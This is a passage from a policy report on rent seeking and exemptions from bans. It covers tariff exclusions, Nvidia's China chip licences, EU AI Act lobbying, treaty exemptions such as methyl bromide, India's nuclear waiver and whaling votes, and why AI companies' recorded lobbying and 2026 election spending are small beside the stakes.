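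Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued publicly that the controls would encourage Chinese competitors. In July the government changed course and signalled that it might allow the sales. The following month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in exchange for export licences, according to an anonymous source familiar with the deal quoted in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025).

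Trump confirmed the arrangement. By his account in OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025), Huang asked him to ease the restrictions, Trump asked for 20% of the sales in return, and Huang negotiated him down to 15%. In December the government also allowed sales of the H200, a chip several times as powerful, in return for 25% of the sales, according to Yicai Global's *US Allows Nvidia to Sell H200 AI Chips to China*.

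HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved* cites an estimate that Nvidia could have sold about $23 billion worth of chips to China in 2025. The article says the estimate is for the H200, but it probably means the H20, the chip Nvidia had been selling there. On sales of that size, the government would receive $3.45 billion at 15% and $5.75 billion at 25%. These payments are transfers, so they don't count as social waste.

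A fee can reduce waste by leaving less of the rent to compete for. If half of the $23 billion in sales were profit, a 25% fee on sales would take half of that profit, and in the simple models, halving the rent halves the spending on lobbying. But when the president negotiates the fee in person, firms can also lobby to lower it. Cutting it from 20% to 15% would save Nvidia $1.15 billion a year on the same sales.

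Trump's account is good evidence that Huang asked for relief and bargained over the terms, but weaker evidence that his lobbying changed the policy. Fortune (2025) described the July reversal as part of a truce in the trade war with China, so Washington may have been using the chips to bargain with Beijing. Jennifer Lind, an international relations expert at Dartmouth College, told Fortune (2025) that the deal suggested decisions driven by "political whim and personalist politics" instead of careful calculations about Chinese military power, but she was also inferring the motive from the deal.

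The exemption also proved less valuable than it looked. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia received a licence in February 2026 for a small number of H200s, subject to inspection in the United States and a 25% duty. It was unclear whether Beijing would let the chips in, and Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its sales forecast. A firm applying under the MIRI draft could likewise persuade one government and gain nothing because another refused.

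The US government restricted Anthropic's AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and later lifted the restriction. Anthropic had an interest in getting it lifted, but officials might have been responding to lobbying, new safeguards or a different assessment of the risk. The outcome alone isn't enough to tell which.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on others that it calls high-risk, and leaves most of the rest alone. Developers therefore had a reason to lobby over how systems were classified. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal focused on uses, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, as Billy Perrigo reported in Time in June 2023.

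That same month, the European Parliament voted to impose duties on developers of all foundation models, the large models that other products depend on. France, Germany and Italy opposed this in November and proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had also argued that the law should regulate uses rather than models. The three governments had their own reasons for wanting European AI companies to succeed, so it is hard to tell how much the firms' lobbying changed their position.

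The December 2023 compromise gave the developers part of what they wanted. Anyone who sells a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with lighter duties for many freely available models. Heavier duties, such as assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents, apply only to models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit for new training in the MIRI draft. Developers can still argue that a model above that threshold is an exception.

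Developers of more specialised systems also gained a narrower definition of "high-risk". A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasons and register the system.

Governments also won exceptions. Parliament had voted to ban live facial recognition in public places, but member states wanted their police to be able to use it. The final Article 5 bans police from using it except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Police need prior authorisation, but in urgent cases they can start without it if they request it within 24 hours. Another article exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security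 purposes.

The governments didn't have to hire lobbyists to get these exceptions, because the law could not pass without the support of most member states. The United States and China would have even more power over the terms of the MIRI draft. They could write exemptions for their armed forces into the agreement before any firm could apply for one.

In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The delay works as a temporary exemption for every developer of these systems, including those that never lobbied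 for it. Firms that had spent money preparing for the original deadline gained the least.

### Prizes, effort and discretion

| Exemption | Who decided | Prize | Recorded effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese goods, 2018–20 | USTR, case by case | $14 billion in duties | about 53,000 requests |
| Steel and aluminium, 2018–19 | Commerce Department, after objections | duties of 25% and 10% | over 106,000 requests |
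| Tariffs of 2025–26 | the president | up to $140 billion a year | $14.6 million or $908 million, depending on the measure |
| Nvidia's chips for China | the president | about $23 billion a year in sales | public criticism and direct talks |
| EU AI Act | Parliament and member states | unknown savings for developers, police powers for states | position papers and pressure from governments |

The models predict that firms will spend more when the prize is larger and when the decision is easier to influence. These cases can't test that properly, because the recorded effort takes a different form in each. Agencies with written criteria received tens of thousands of requests, which are easy to count. When the president decided, a conversation with him could matter more than many written requests, but nobody reports how much a chief executive spent to get the meeting.

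Discretion also seems to affect applicants differently. The USTR study suggests that officials with more discretion used some of it to reward friends and punish opponents. Both groups might then spend little on lobbying, as in the raffle with a favoured applicant. Low spending could therefore occur even in a highly political process, where the winners had established their connections years earlier.

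The comparison has other limits. Fotak and colleagues' main sample contains only 13% of the requests for exclusions from the China tariffs, all from publicly traded firms, and small private importers may have fared differently. Firms that expected a refusal may never have applied. Among the firms that applied, those with the strongest cases may also have been the most willing to pay for lobbying, which would make lobbying look more effective than it was. Nvidia's dealings with Trump attracted attention because the company and the sums were so large, but a small chipmaker that quietly asked for a licence and failed would probably leave no public record.

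These governments were also all willing to grant exemptions. Trump used tariffs and chip controls partly as bargaining tools that he could relax in return for something else. Governments that agreed to a global AI ban because they feared a catastrophe might be much less willing to trade parts of it away, at least while the fear lasted.

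## What have states paid for exemptions from international bans?

Governments agreed to restrict a farm chemical, nuclear trade and whaling because they feared lasting harm. Some later wanted exemptions for their own industries or for an ally. Companies seeking exemptions mostly rely on lobbyists and donations. Governments could also use foreign aid, reactor contracts and threats, which don't appear in any lobbying register.

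### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that farmers use to kill soil pests before planting, and it damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, industrialised countries had to stop producing and importing it after 1 January 2005, and developing countries ten years later. The ban did not cover some uses, such as quarantine treatment of traded goods. For most others, a government needed a critical-use exemption, which set the number of tonnes allowed each year.

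American growers applied to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the US government then asked the treaty's members for an exemption on the growers' behalf. The government had to show that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and that existing stocks couldn't meet the need. A technical committee checked each request and could recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, but the treaty's members decided. Each round took up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

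The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes the committee's findings. UNEP's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, in *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), lists what the industrialised countries asked for and what they got:

| Year | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 86% |
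| 2006 | 15,618 | 13,418 | 86% |
| 2007 | 10,678 | 9,161 | 86% |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84% |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 84% |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,867 | 96% |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 80% |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 | 86% |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 | 82% |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 100% |
| 2015 | 412 | 412 | 100% |
| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 100% |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 92% |

The United States received 9,553 tonnes for 2005, which was 89% of its request and 60% of the total that members approved. Governments had asked for more than their growers turned out to need. They reported that growers used about 11,500 tonnes that year, or 72% of the approved total, and the European Union used only 58% of its share.

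American companies also held 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the US exemption for the following year. The committee points out that stocks are privately owned and may not be available to the growers who need them. Even so, the size of the stockpile suggests that the treaty's members applied the test on existing stocks loosely.

The amounts fell mainly because growers switched to other chemicals, steam, or methods that need no soil. The rules encouraged this by requiring each government with an exemption to submit a plan for ending its critical uses. New requests were not supposed to increase consumption except in unforeseen circumstances. The European Union stopped requesting exemptions after 2008, while the United States received them until 2016. Some of the apparent progress may have come from growers using up old stocks, and the committee suspects that about 1,000 tonnes remain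 unreported.

Developing countries asked for only 505 tonnes for 2015, the first year of their ban, and received 333. They had already replaced over 90% of the uses that the treaty controlled, largely through projects paid for by their own governments and by other countries, either directly or through the treaty's fund, so fewer of their growers needed an exemption. By 2025 Canada had the only remaining exemption among industrialised countries. It had asked for 2.85 tonnes for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island, where concerns about groundwater ruled out the main alternative chemicals.

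None of these documents mentions a government paying another for its support. The main cost was probably the work of preparing and reviewing the requests. There were more than 140 for 2005, so if each took two person-years (a guess), the total for that year was about 280 person-years. Down To Earth (2004) reported that diplomats also needed two meetings in 2004 to settle the exemptions for 2005.

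The treaty also set no fixed total of exemptions for governments to compete over. Approving Israel's request did not reduce what the United States could receive, so neither had to outspend the other. An AI ban that awarded a single training licence would give governments a much stronger reason to outspend each other.

### India's nuclear waiver

India's exemption from the rules on nuclear trade took three years of American diplomacy. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), founded after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, sets common rules for nuclear exports and had 45 member countries in 2008. Since 1992, its rules had barred most nuclear sales to any country that wasn't a recognised nuclear-weapon state, unless that country opened all its nuclear sites to international inspection. India had nuclear weapons, but it had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had first tested a device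 too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under it. India wasn't willing to open its weapons sites, so it could buy almost nothing from NSG members.

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to cooperate on civilian nuclear power. They needed a waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which decides by consensus, so any member could block it. The United States proposed a text in August 2008, and other members responded with more than 50 amendments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008). Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. They wanted to end trade if India tested another nuclear weapon and to prohibit sales of technology that can produce material for bombs.

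The US ambassador in New Delhi then told the six countries' envoys that Washington was shocked and that India felt betrayed, according to diplomats quoted by Dawn. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice lobbied foreign officials by phone, and Singh and his foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, also made calls. Business Standard reported that Russia lobbied Switzerland while the United States lobbied New Zealand.

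*NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008) describes how opposition to the waiver faded over 76 hours of talks in Vienna. Seven countries were still opposed after the first day. Mukherjee then repeated India's promise not to test nuclear weapons, and by the early hours of the third day only Austria and Ireland were still opposed, reportedly with Chinese encouragement. Bush reportedly telephoned President Hu Jintao. The Chinese delegation stayed away from the last session, and the group approved the waiver three hours later.

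The final text does not require trade to end after a test. The Indian journalist Siddharth Varadarajan (2008) reports that the Norwegians, the Dutch and others suggested, as a compromise, that the text refer to Mukherjee's statement. If a member thinks India has broken its word, the group must meet, but it can cut off trade only by consensus. The consensus rule made the waiver hard to win, but it now allows a single friendly government to protect it. A methyl bromide exemption, by contrast, ended unless the treaty's members approved a new one.

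In return, India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors and all future civilian reactors under permanent inspection, and to align its export controls with the group's. Srivastava considers these steps a gain for non-proliferation whatever one thinks of the deal. But many of India's promises repeated its existing policy. India also promised a stronger inspection agreement, which the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* calls largely symbolic because India would go on making weapons material at sites closed to inspectors.

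India's backers also expected business. By late 2007 France had agreed to build six reactors in India, and Russia four more. Four days after the waiver, India's foreign secretary sent Washington a letter about buying American reactors. The US government had apparently requested the letter to help get the deal through Congress, according to Varadarajan's *Dear Bill… the Foreign Secretary’s letter about 10,000 MW* (2008). According to Rediff's *NPC approaches US companies for nuke technology*, a senior US official told a lawmaker that India intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of capacity from American firms and would set aside at least two sites for them.

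At a guess of $4 billion per 1,000 megawatts, those reactors would cost $40 billion. India would get reactors for its money, so its concession for the exemption is only the amount by which the American price exceeds the best rival offer. If that were 10% of the American price, India would be giving up $4 billion. This assumes that India would go through with the purchase, and Varadarajan thought the letter was carefully worded to keep India's options open.

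The talks themselves cost little by comparison. Even if each of the 45 governments had kept four diplomats in the room for all 76 hours, that would have been about 13,700 working hours, or seven person-years. Three years of preparation would have taken many times more staff time, but would still have cost a tiny fraction of the value of the reactor contracts.

What the holdouts received is harder to establish. The Carnegie Endowment counted only a dozen superficial changes to the American text. One diplomat said afterwards that many felt "pressured to some extent into a decision by the Americans". The New Zealand Herald reported that New Zealand gave way after strong US pressure. None of these accounts describes a specific threat or reward. The holdouts may have feared worse relations with Washington, or decided that they couldn't resist nearly every other supplier alone.

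Bush also had to make concessions at home to win votes. The chairman of the House foreign affairs committee allowed a quick vote on the agreement after Rice promised that banning the most sensitive exports to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be America's "highest priority" in the NSG.

### Whaling votes and Japanese aid

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling from 1986. The 1946 whaling convention already contained an exemption, Article VIII, which lets any member government issue its citizens permits to kill whales for scientific research. The government decides how many whales may be killed. Japan killed hundreds a year under such permits, without needing other governments' approval, and sold the meat. In 2014, however, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific research.

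Restoring openly commercial whaling was harder because it required a large majority in the commission, where each member has one vote and any country can join for a modest fee. Between 1991 and 2006, the commission grew from 40 members to 70. Many of the new members were poor countries that voted with Japan, including landlocked Mongolia and Mali. Critics accused Japan of buying their votes with aid.

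Miller and Dolšak (2007) and Strand and Tuman (2009) studied whether Japanese aid depended on how countries voted. Strand and Tuman looked at very small states in Latin America and the Caribbean. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, found their evidence unconvincing. Both studies considered only Japanese aid, so they could not tell whether a country that received more from Japan was also receiving more from other donors. When Dippel repeated the analyses and allowed for lasting differences between countries, the results disappeared.

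Dippel's study compares aid from Japan, which favoured whaling, with aid from the United States, Britain and France, which opposed it throughout. When a country began voting with Japan, Dippel compared the change in its Japanese aid with the change in its aid from the other three donors, and with changes in aid to countries that had not switched. If Japan was rewarding votes, only Japanese aid should have risen, whereas all four donors should have given more to a country that was simply becoming more open to the world.

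The study covers aid from 1982 to 2006 and votes from 1991 to 2006, and counts a country as pro-whaling in any year it voted with Japan on more than 75% of proposals. Countries received about $11 more Japanese aid per resident in the years they were pro-whaling. The timing also fits a reward, since Japanese aid did not rise before a country joined Japan's side, but was about $9 per resident higher a year after and $18 higher from the second year onwards.

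This was cheap for Japan because many of the countries were tiny. The four that most influenced the result, Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, together had about 300,000 residents. At $18 per resident, the extra aid comes to $5.4 million a year, or less than $1.4 million per vote. This is a rough figure because these four countries may have received more than the average increase.

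Aid from the anti-whaling donors fell when countries joined Japan's side, but it had begun to fall three or four years earlier. Once Dippel accounts for that earlier decline, the evidence that donors punished these countries for joining disappears in the full sample, though some remains in a narrower one. The estimated losses from the three donors add up to about $50 per resident, almost three times what Japan gave. A government would be unlikely to accept that trade knowingly, so most of the fall probably had other causes. Japan may have found it easier to recruit countries that were already losing aid.

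The evidence for rewards is stronger, but countries did not join Japan's side at random. Japan also wanted access to fishing grounds, and the same small states may have offered both votes and access. Sustainable Security's *The Complex Drivers of Japanese Whaling Policy* (2017) cites studies suggesting that the fisheries ministry benefited most from Japan's aid policy. Some recipients had whaling interests of their own. In Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations*, a Japanese official who rejected the accusations pointed out that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines hunts humpback whales and that anti-whaling countries such as Argentina also received Japanese aid.

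Japanese officials have sometimes been less categorical. When iWitness News (2018) asked a foreign ministry official about the fisheries buildings Japan had donated in the Caribbean, he answered, "I won't say whether our support is linked or not".

Similar exchanges may happen where more is at stake, such as in the UN Security Council. In *The Dirty Work-Hypothesis*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2019) studied Council votes from 1960 to 2015 and found that American allies received more US aid when they voted with the United States. They argue that the United States rewards countries less popular with American voters through international organisations such as the International Monetary Fund, where the favour is harder to see.

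Japan got little for its money. In 2006 Japan and its allies narrowly passed a declaration criticising the moratorium, but they never came close to the votes needed to end it. Opinio Juris' *Whale Wars* (2005) describes Britain and Australia recruiting anti-whaling countries in turn. Each of those recruits offset more than one of Japan's, because one new opponent cancels out two new supporters when a change needs two-thirds of the votes, and three when it needs three-quarters. In 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

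### Blocking a ban

Under a consensus rule, a single opponent can block a ban no matter how many countries support it, so stopping one takes very little effort. The November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva are a recent example. They were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which works by consensus. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028 on weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

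Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text grew weaker. On Friday the draft first proposed a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, supporters offered to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. the phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

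The countries agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord, with no commitment to binding rules. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates such rules, and some of the account comes from hallway conversations. But the Associated Press reported the same outcome in the Los Angeles Times, and said that Russia, the United States and other leading developers of such weapons wanted fewer constraints. The UN's disarmament chief, however, called the result a "significant achievement".

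India and the United States had to win over every government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but Russia did not have to persuade anyone. Its delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. This took almost no effort, while supporters of a treaty spent a week drafting compromises.

Blocking a ban, unlike winning an exemption, also leaves rivals free to continue. Suppose an AI ban would cost a country $10 billion a year, and an exemption would save it that loss and earn it another $5 billion because its rivals had stopped. If persuading other governments to grant the exemption cost more than $5 billion a year, the country would do better to block the ban. A government that feared a rival might win an exemption would have another reason to block the ban.

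A country with a veto can also refuse to sign until the text contains the exemption it wants, as the United States or China could with the MIRI draft. It gives up nothing if the others give in.

A country that obstructs negotiations can face consequences if the others negotiate elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute, in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), urged governments to move talks on autonomous weapons to an assembly where a majority could act. But a treaty negotiated there would not bind countries that refused to join, so Russia and the United States could keep their weapons and face only whatever embarrassment or pressure the treaty created.

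### Transfers and waste between states

States paid in several ways, and only some of them use up resources:

| Means | Example | Transfer | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | Japanese aid to Caribbean states | what the aid is worth to the recipient | the rest of its cost |
| Trade | India's plan to buy American reactors | extra profit for the seller | extra cost of a less suitable reactor |
| Promises | inspections of Indian reactors | none | inspections that serve no purpose |
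| Diplomatic time | the talks in Vienna and Geneva | none | most of it, unless the talks improve the rules |
| Threats | loss of access to fishing waters | catch that goes to other fleets | fish or trade that everyone loses |

Aid is mainly a transfer, but less so when it comes as a building instead of cash. If Japan spends $5 million on a fish-processing plant that is worth $3 million to the island that receives it, $2 million is wasted. The island might still accept, since it pays nothing. The donor may prefer to give a building because a fisheries project looks like ordinary development aid, whereas cash for a government that has just changed its vote looks like a bribe.

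Threats are especially hard to count because successful ones cost almost nothing. Dippel cites research by the lawyer David Caron, who concluded that several states, including Iceland, Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union, would have opted out of the moratorium if they hadn't faced sanctions on trade and access to fishing waters. In the early 1980s the United States threatened to exclude Japan from American fishing grounds unless it accepted the moratorium. Japan complied, so the threat worked without any measurable spending. The United States made this threat to defend the ban, which shows that resisting exemptions can also be cheap for a powerful state.

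States sometimes obtain exemptions in return for later favours. If Hu cooperated with Bush over India in exchange for American help on another matter, that help could have been anything from a friendly statement to a major concession. It would be a transfer if China gained what the United States gave up. But a government could also return a favour by making a bad decision on another issue, such as ignoring another country's treaty violation, which would harm people who had no part in the bargain.

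Transfers also encourage others to compete for them. A country that joins an organisation to sell its vote wastes the time of the delegates it must send to meetings on subjects it otherwise wouldn't care about. Under the MIRI draft, small countries could do this mainly in the Research Controls division, where every member has a representative. If the division decided by vote, a state seeking a narrow definition could buy votes there for about the same low price as in the whaling commission.

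## Why is recorded lobbying so small beside the stakes?

In 1972 Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns cost about $200 million that year, while federal spending and regulation affected hundreds of billions. If donors were buying policies and earning a normal return, the policies could have been worth only $250–300 million to them. The Tullock paradox is that recorded spending on political influence is tiny compared with the rents at stake.

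The best-known evidence comes from Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* Candidates, parties and political organisations raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, when the federal government spent $2 trillion. Some industries gave remarkably little compared with what they received:

| Industry | Donations in 2000 | Government money | Donations as a share |
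|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts | 0.01% |
| Crops | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | 0.015% |
| Dairy | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion in price supports | 0.13% |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies | 2% |

These shares exaggerate the paradox. A defence firm has to build the aircraft the government pays for, so only its extra profit is a rent. If that profit were 5% of the contracts' value, donations would be 0.2% of the rent. The shares also leave out lobbying, on which interest groups spent $3 billion in 1997–98, about ten times what their political action committees gave. If defence firms spent in the same proportion, their total would be about 2% of the rent. That is still far below the 50% that two equal firms would together spend in a raffle.

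Legal limits on donations don't explain the gap. Only 4% of political action committees' contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the $10,000 limit, and 40% of the 500 largest American companies didn't have a committee.

### Returns of 22,000%

Some estimates suggest that political spending costs far less than the benefits it secures. The sugar industry kept its subsidy in 1985 by 267 votes to 146. One study estimated that without the industry's donations it would have lost by 203 to 210, and that a $3,000 donation was almost certain to secure a vote. At that price, the 64 extra votes would have cost $192,000, while the subsidy was worth more than $5 billion over five years. The $192,000 excludes lobbying and donations to members who would have voted for the subsidy anyway.

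A larger example is the American tax holiday of 2004, which let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of about 5% instead of 35%. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009) that companies that lobbied for it saved more than $220 in tax for each dollar they spent on lobbying.

The $220 return per dollar counts the whole tax cut as a result of lobbying. If Congress had a 50% chance of passing the cut without lobbying, and lobbying raised the chance to 51%, each dollar spent brought an expected gain of only $2.20. If lobbying raised the chance by less than about half a percentage point, the companies could expect to lose money. Because the calculation is based on a successful campaign, it also leaves out what other companies spent on failed ones.

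Karam Kang (2016) tried to avoid these problems in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, which covers both failed and successful proposals. She found that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, but the average return was still over 130% because the policies were worth so much. The tariff exclusions that Fotak and colleagues studied also suggest that lobbying had a small effect, if any. These results make lobbying look like a good investment, but not nearly as good as the tax holiday makes it look.

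Spending may also be low because officials mainly want information from lobbyists. *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, a 2020 review by Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, distinguishes lobbying that supplies information from lobbying that trades favours. A technical report costs about the same to write whether the decision is worth $10 million or $10 billion, so spending on information need not rise with the stakes.

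### What AI companies report

From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million lobbying the US federal government, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae. Each was a quarterly record for the company. Exame (2026) gives the same figures, rounded, from The Verge's separate analysis of the filings.

The three amounts add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods. Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the public but leaves out contacts with many federal officials. OpenAI and Anthropic used the definition in the lobbying law. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they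 don't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the three amounts. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately, which would count those fees twice if the companies' own reports already included them.

Both totals are tiny compared with the companies' value. Infobae reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are seeking valuations of up to $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. At those valuations, a law that reduced their value by 1% would cost their owners about $29 billion. At their third-quarter rate, the two companies spend less than $15 million a year on lobbying, or about 0.05% of that loss. At its own third-quarter rate, Nvidia spends $8.6 million a year, less than 1% of the $1.15 billion it would save each year from the lower fee on Chinese chip sales that Jensen Huang negotiated.

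Older technology companies spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any Big Tech company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work for all clients in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026).

Not all of this spending is rent seeking. The subjects in Anthropic's filing include child safety and the electricity costs of data centres. None of the money was spent seeking exemptions from a ban, because no ban exists.

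### Spending on the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors put far more money into elections than into recorded lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations before the November elections. The money went to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors and to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but aren't allowed to coordinate with candidates.

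The largest network, Leading the Future, opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

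CNBC counted about $78.5 million of spending on federal candidates in official filings up to 20 October, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Leading the Future spent about $34 million, and groups that favour stronger safeguards spent $39 million. The breakdown doesn't cover the remaining $5.5 million. About 74% of the total went to primaries, in which parties choose their candidates.

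Other counts differ because they cover different groups and dates. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* reports that Newsweek's total for pro-AI groups was just over $29 million, excluding nonprofits that don't disclose their donors.

Much of the $180 million doesn't appear as spending on federal candidates. Leading the Future alone still had $34 million in late October, and other money may have gone to state elections, general advertising or staff. But even the whole $180 million plus a year of lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic is only 0.7% of the $29 billion.

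### Few, unequal or cautious contestants

*Rent dissipation in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2020) lists several explanations economists have proposed for why lobbying spending is so small beside the stakes, including unequal contestants, risk aversion and free-riding. Each reduces spending in the models, but some would have to be implausibly strong to explain a gap this large.

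Having few contestants doesn't fully explain the low spending. In a raffle, where each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, even two equal firms together spend half the value of the prize. Inequality between contestants can reduce spending much further, but OpenAI and Anthropic are seeking similar valuations and spend similar amounts on lobbying. The two sides in the elections were also about equal.

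Risk aversion more clearly fails to explain the low spending. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spend about $23 million a year at their third-quarter rate. In Cornes and Hartley's model, two firms competing for a very large rent would spend so little only if each would accept $16 million instead of an even chance of winning $1 billion. A trillion-dollar company wouldn't accept that trade, though a start-up close to bankruptcy might.

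### Leaving the cost to others

Free-riding fits the election spending better. Leading the Future wants a single national AI law to override state laws. Such a law would help nearly every developer, whether or not they had donated. The model predicts that only the members with the most to gain will pay in such a contest. The Brockmans and the Andreessen Horowitz donors have given an amount equal to three-quarters of the more than $100 million that technology investors and executives pledged to Leading the Future when it began.

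If lobbying worked like a raffle, with each camp's chance of winning equal to its share of the spending, and donors within a camp didn't share costs, total spending of $180 million would imply that the keenest donor on each side expected to gain $360 million from winning. That is small for the owners of such valuable companies, but it isn't absurd, since a few seats in Congress would not settle the law. Free-riding could therefore explain much of the gap between spending and stakes for laws that affect the whole industry. It can't explain why Nvidia spends so little on lobbying for its own export licences, which mainly benefit Nvidia.

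Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, endorse free-riding, one of Tullock's two explanations. The other is political accountability. Voters dislike open gifts to special interests, so politicians have to hide the gifts, usually at a higher cost.

Lobbying can be low even when a policy is very wasteful. Tullock illustrated this with bus drivers. Suppose a city spends $10 million running nearly empty buses, which gives the drivers it hires $3 million more than they could earn elsewhere. The drivers would gain more if the city simply gave them the $10 million, but voters would notice. Lobbying is low because people are competing for only $3 million, while the other $7 million goes on fuel, buses and work that hardly anyone needs.

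Under an AI ban, a government that couldn't openly exempt a favoured company might pay it to run a medical AI programme that nobody needed. The lobbying records would show little of the cost.

### How much does the money influence politicians?

Companies would also spend little if the money had little effect. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles on whether donations changed how members of Congress voted. In three-quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against the donors' wishes.

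Their own analysis used a business group's ratings, from 0 to 100, of House members' votes from 1978 to 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate committees changed a member's rating by at most 2 points, whereas replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed it by more than 30. When they compared each member's ratings only with the same member's ratings in other years, the effect of donations disappeared.

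"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" concludes that most campaign donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as people give to charity. Individuals provided about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, in donations averaging $115. Politicians who can raise money from millions of people don't need to sell policies to companies. This explanation fits AI campaign money less well, because a handful of very large donors gave most of it.

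The 2026 elections suggest that even very large donations have limited power over voters. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. In a New York primary, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who had written a state AI safety bill. An Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting him. He still lost, 39% to 35%, though he might have done worse without the help.

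Election spending may affect policy even when it fails to change the result, because other politicians may have noticed that writing an AI safety bill can draw heavy spending against them. For weak influence alone to explain why firms spend so little, it would have to be extremely weak. For two equal firms to spend 0.05% of a rent together, Tullock's *r* would have to be 0.001. A firm that doubled its spending would then raise its chance of winning from 50% to only 50.02%.

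Politicians might instead have a lot of influence to offer and sell it cheaply. *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?* (Ansolabehere, 2013) describes an extreme case in which many politicians compete for one firm's support. The firm can play them off against each other and get a valuable policy for a very small contribution. But such bargains should attract other firms, which would bid up the price, as the 2003 article points out, and most firms gave nothing.

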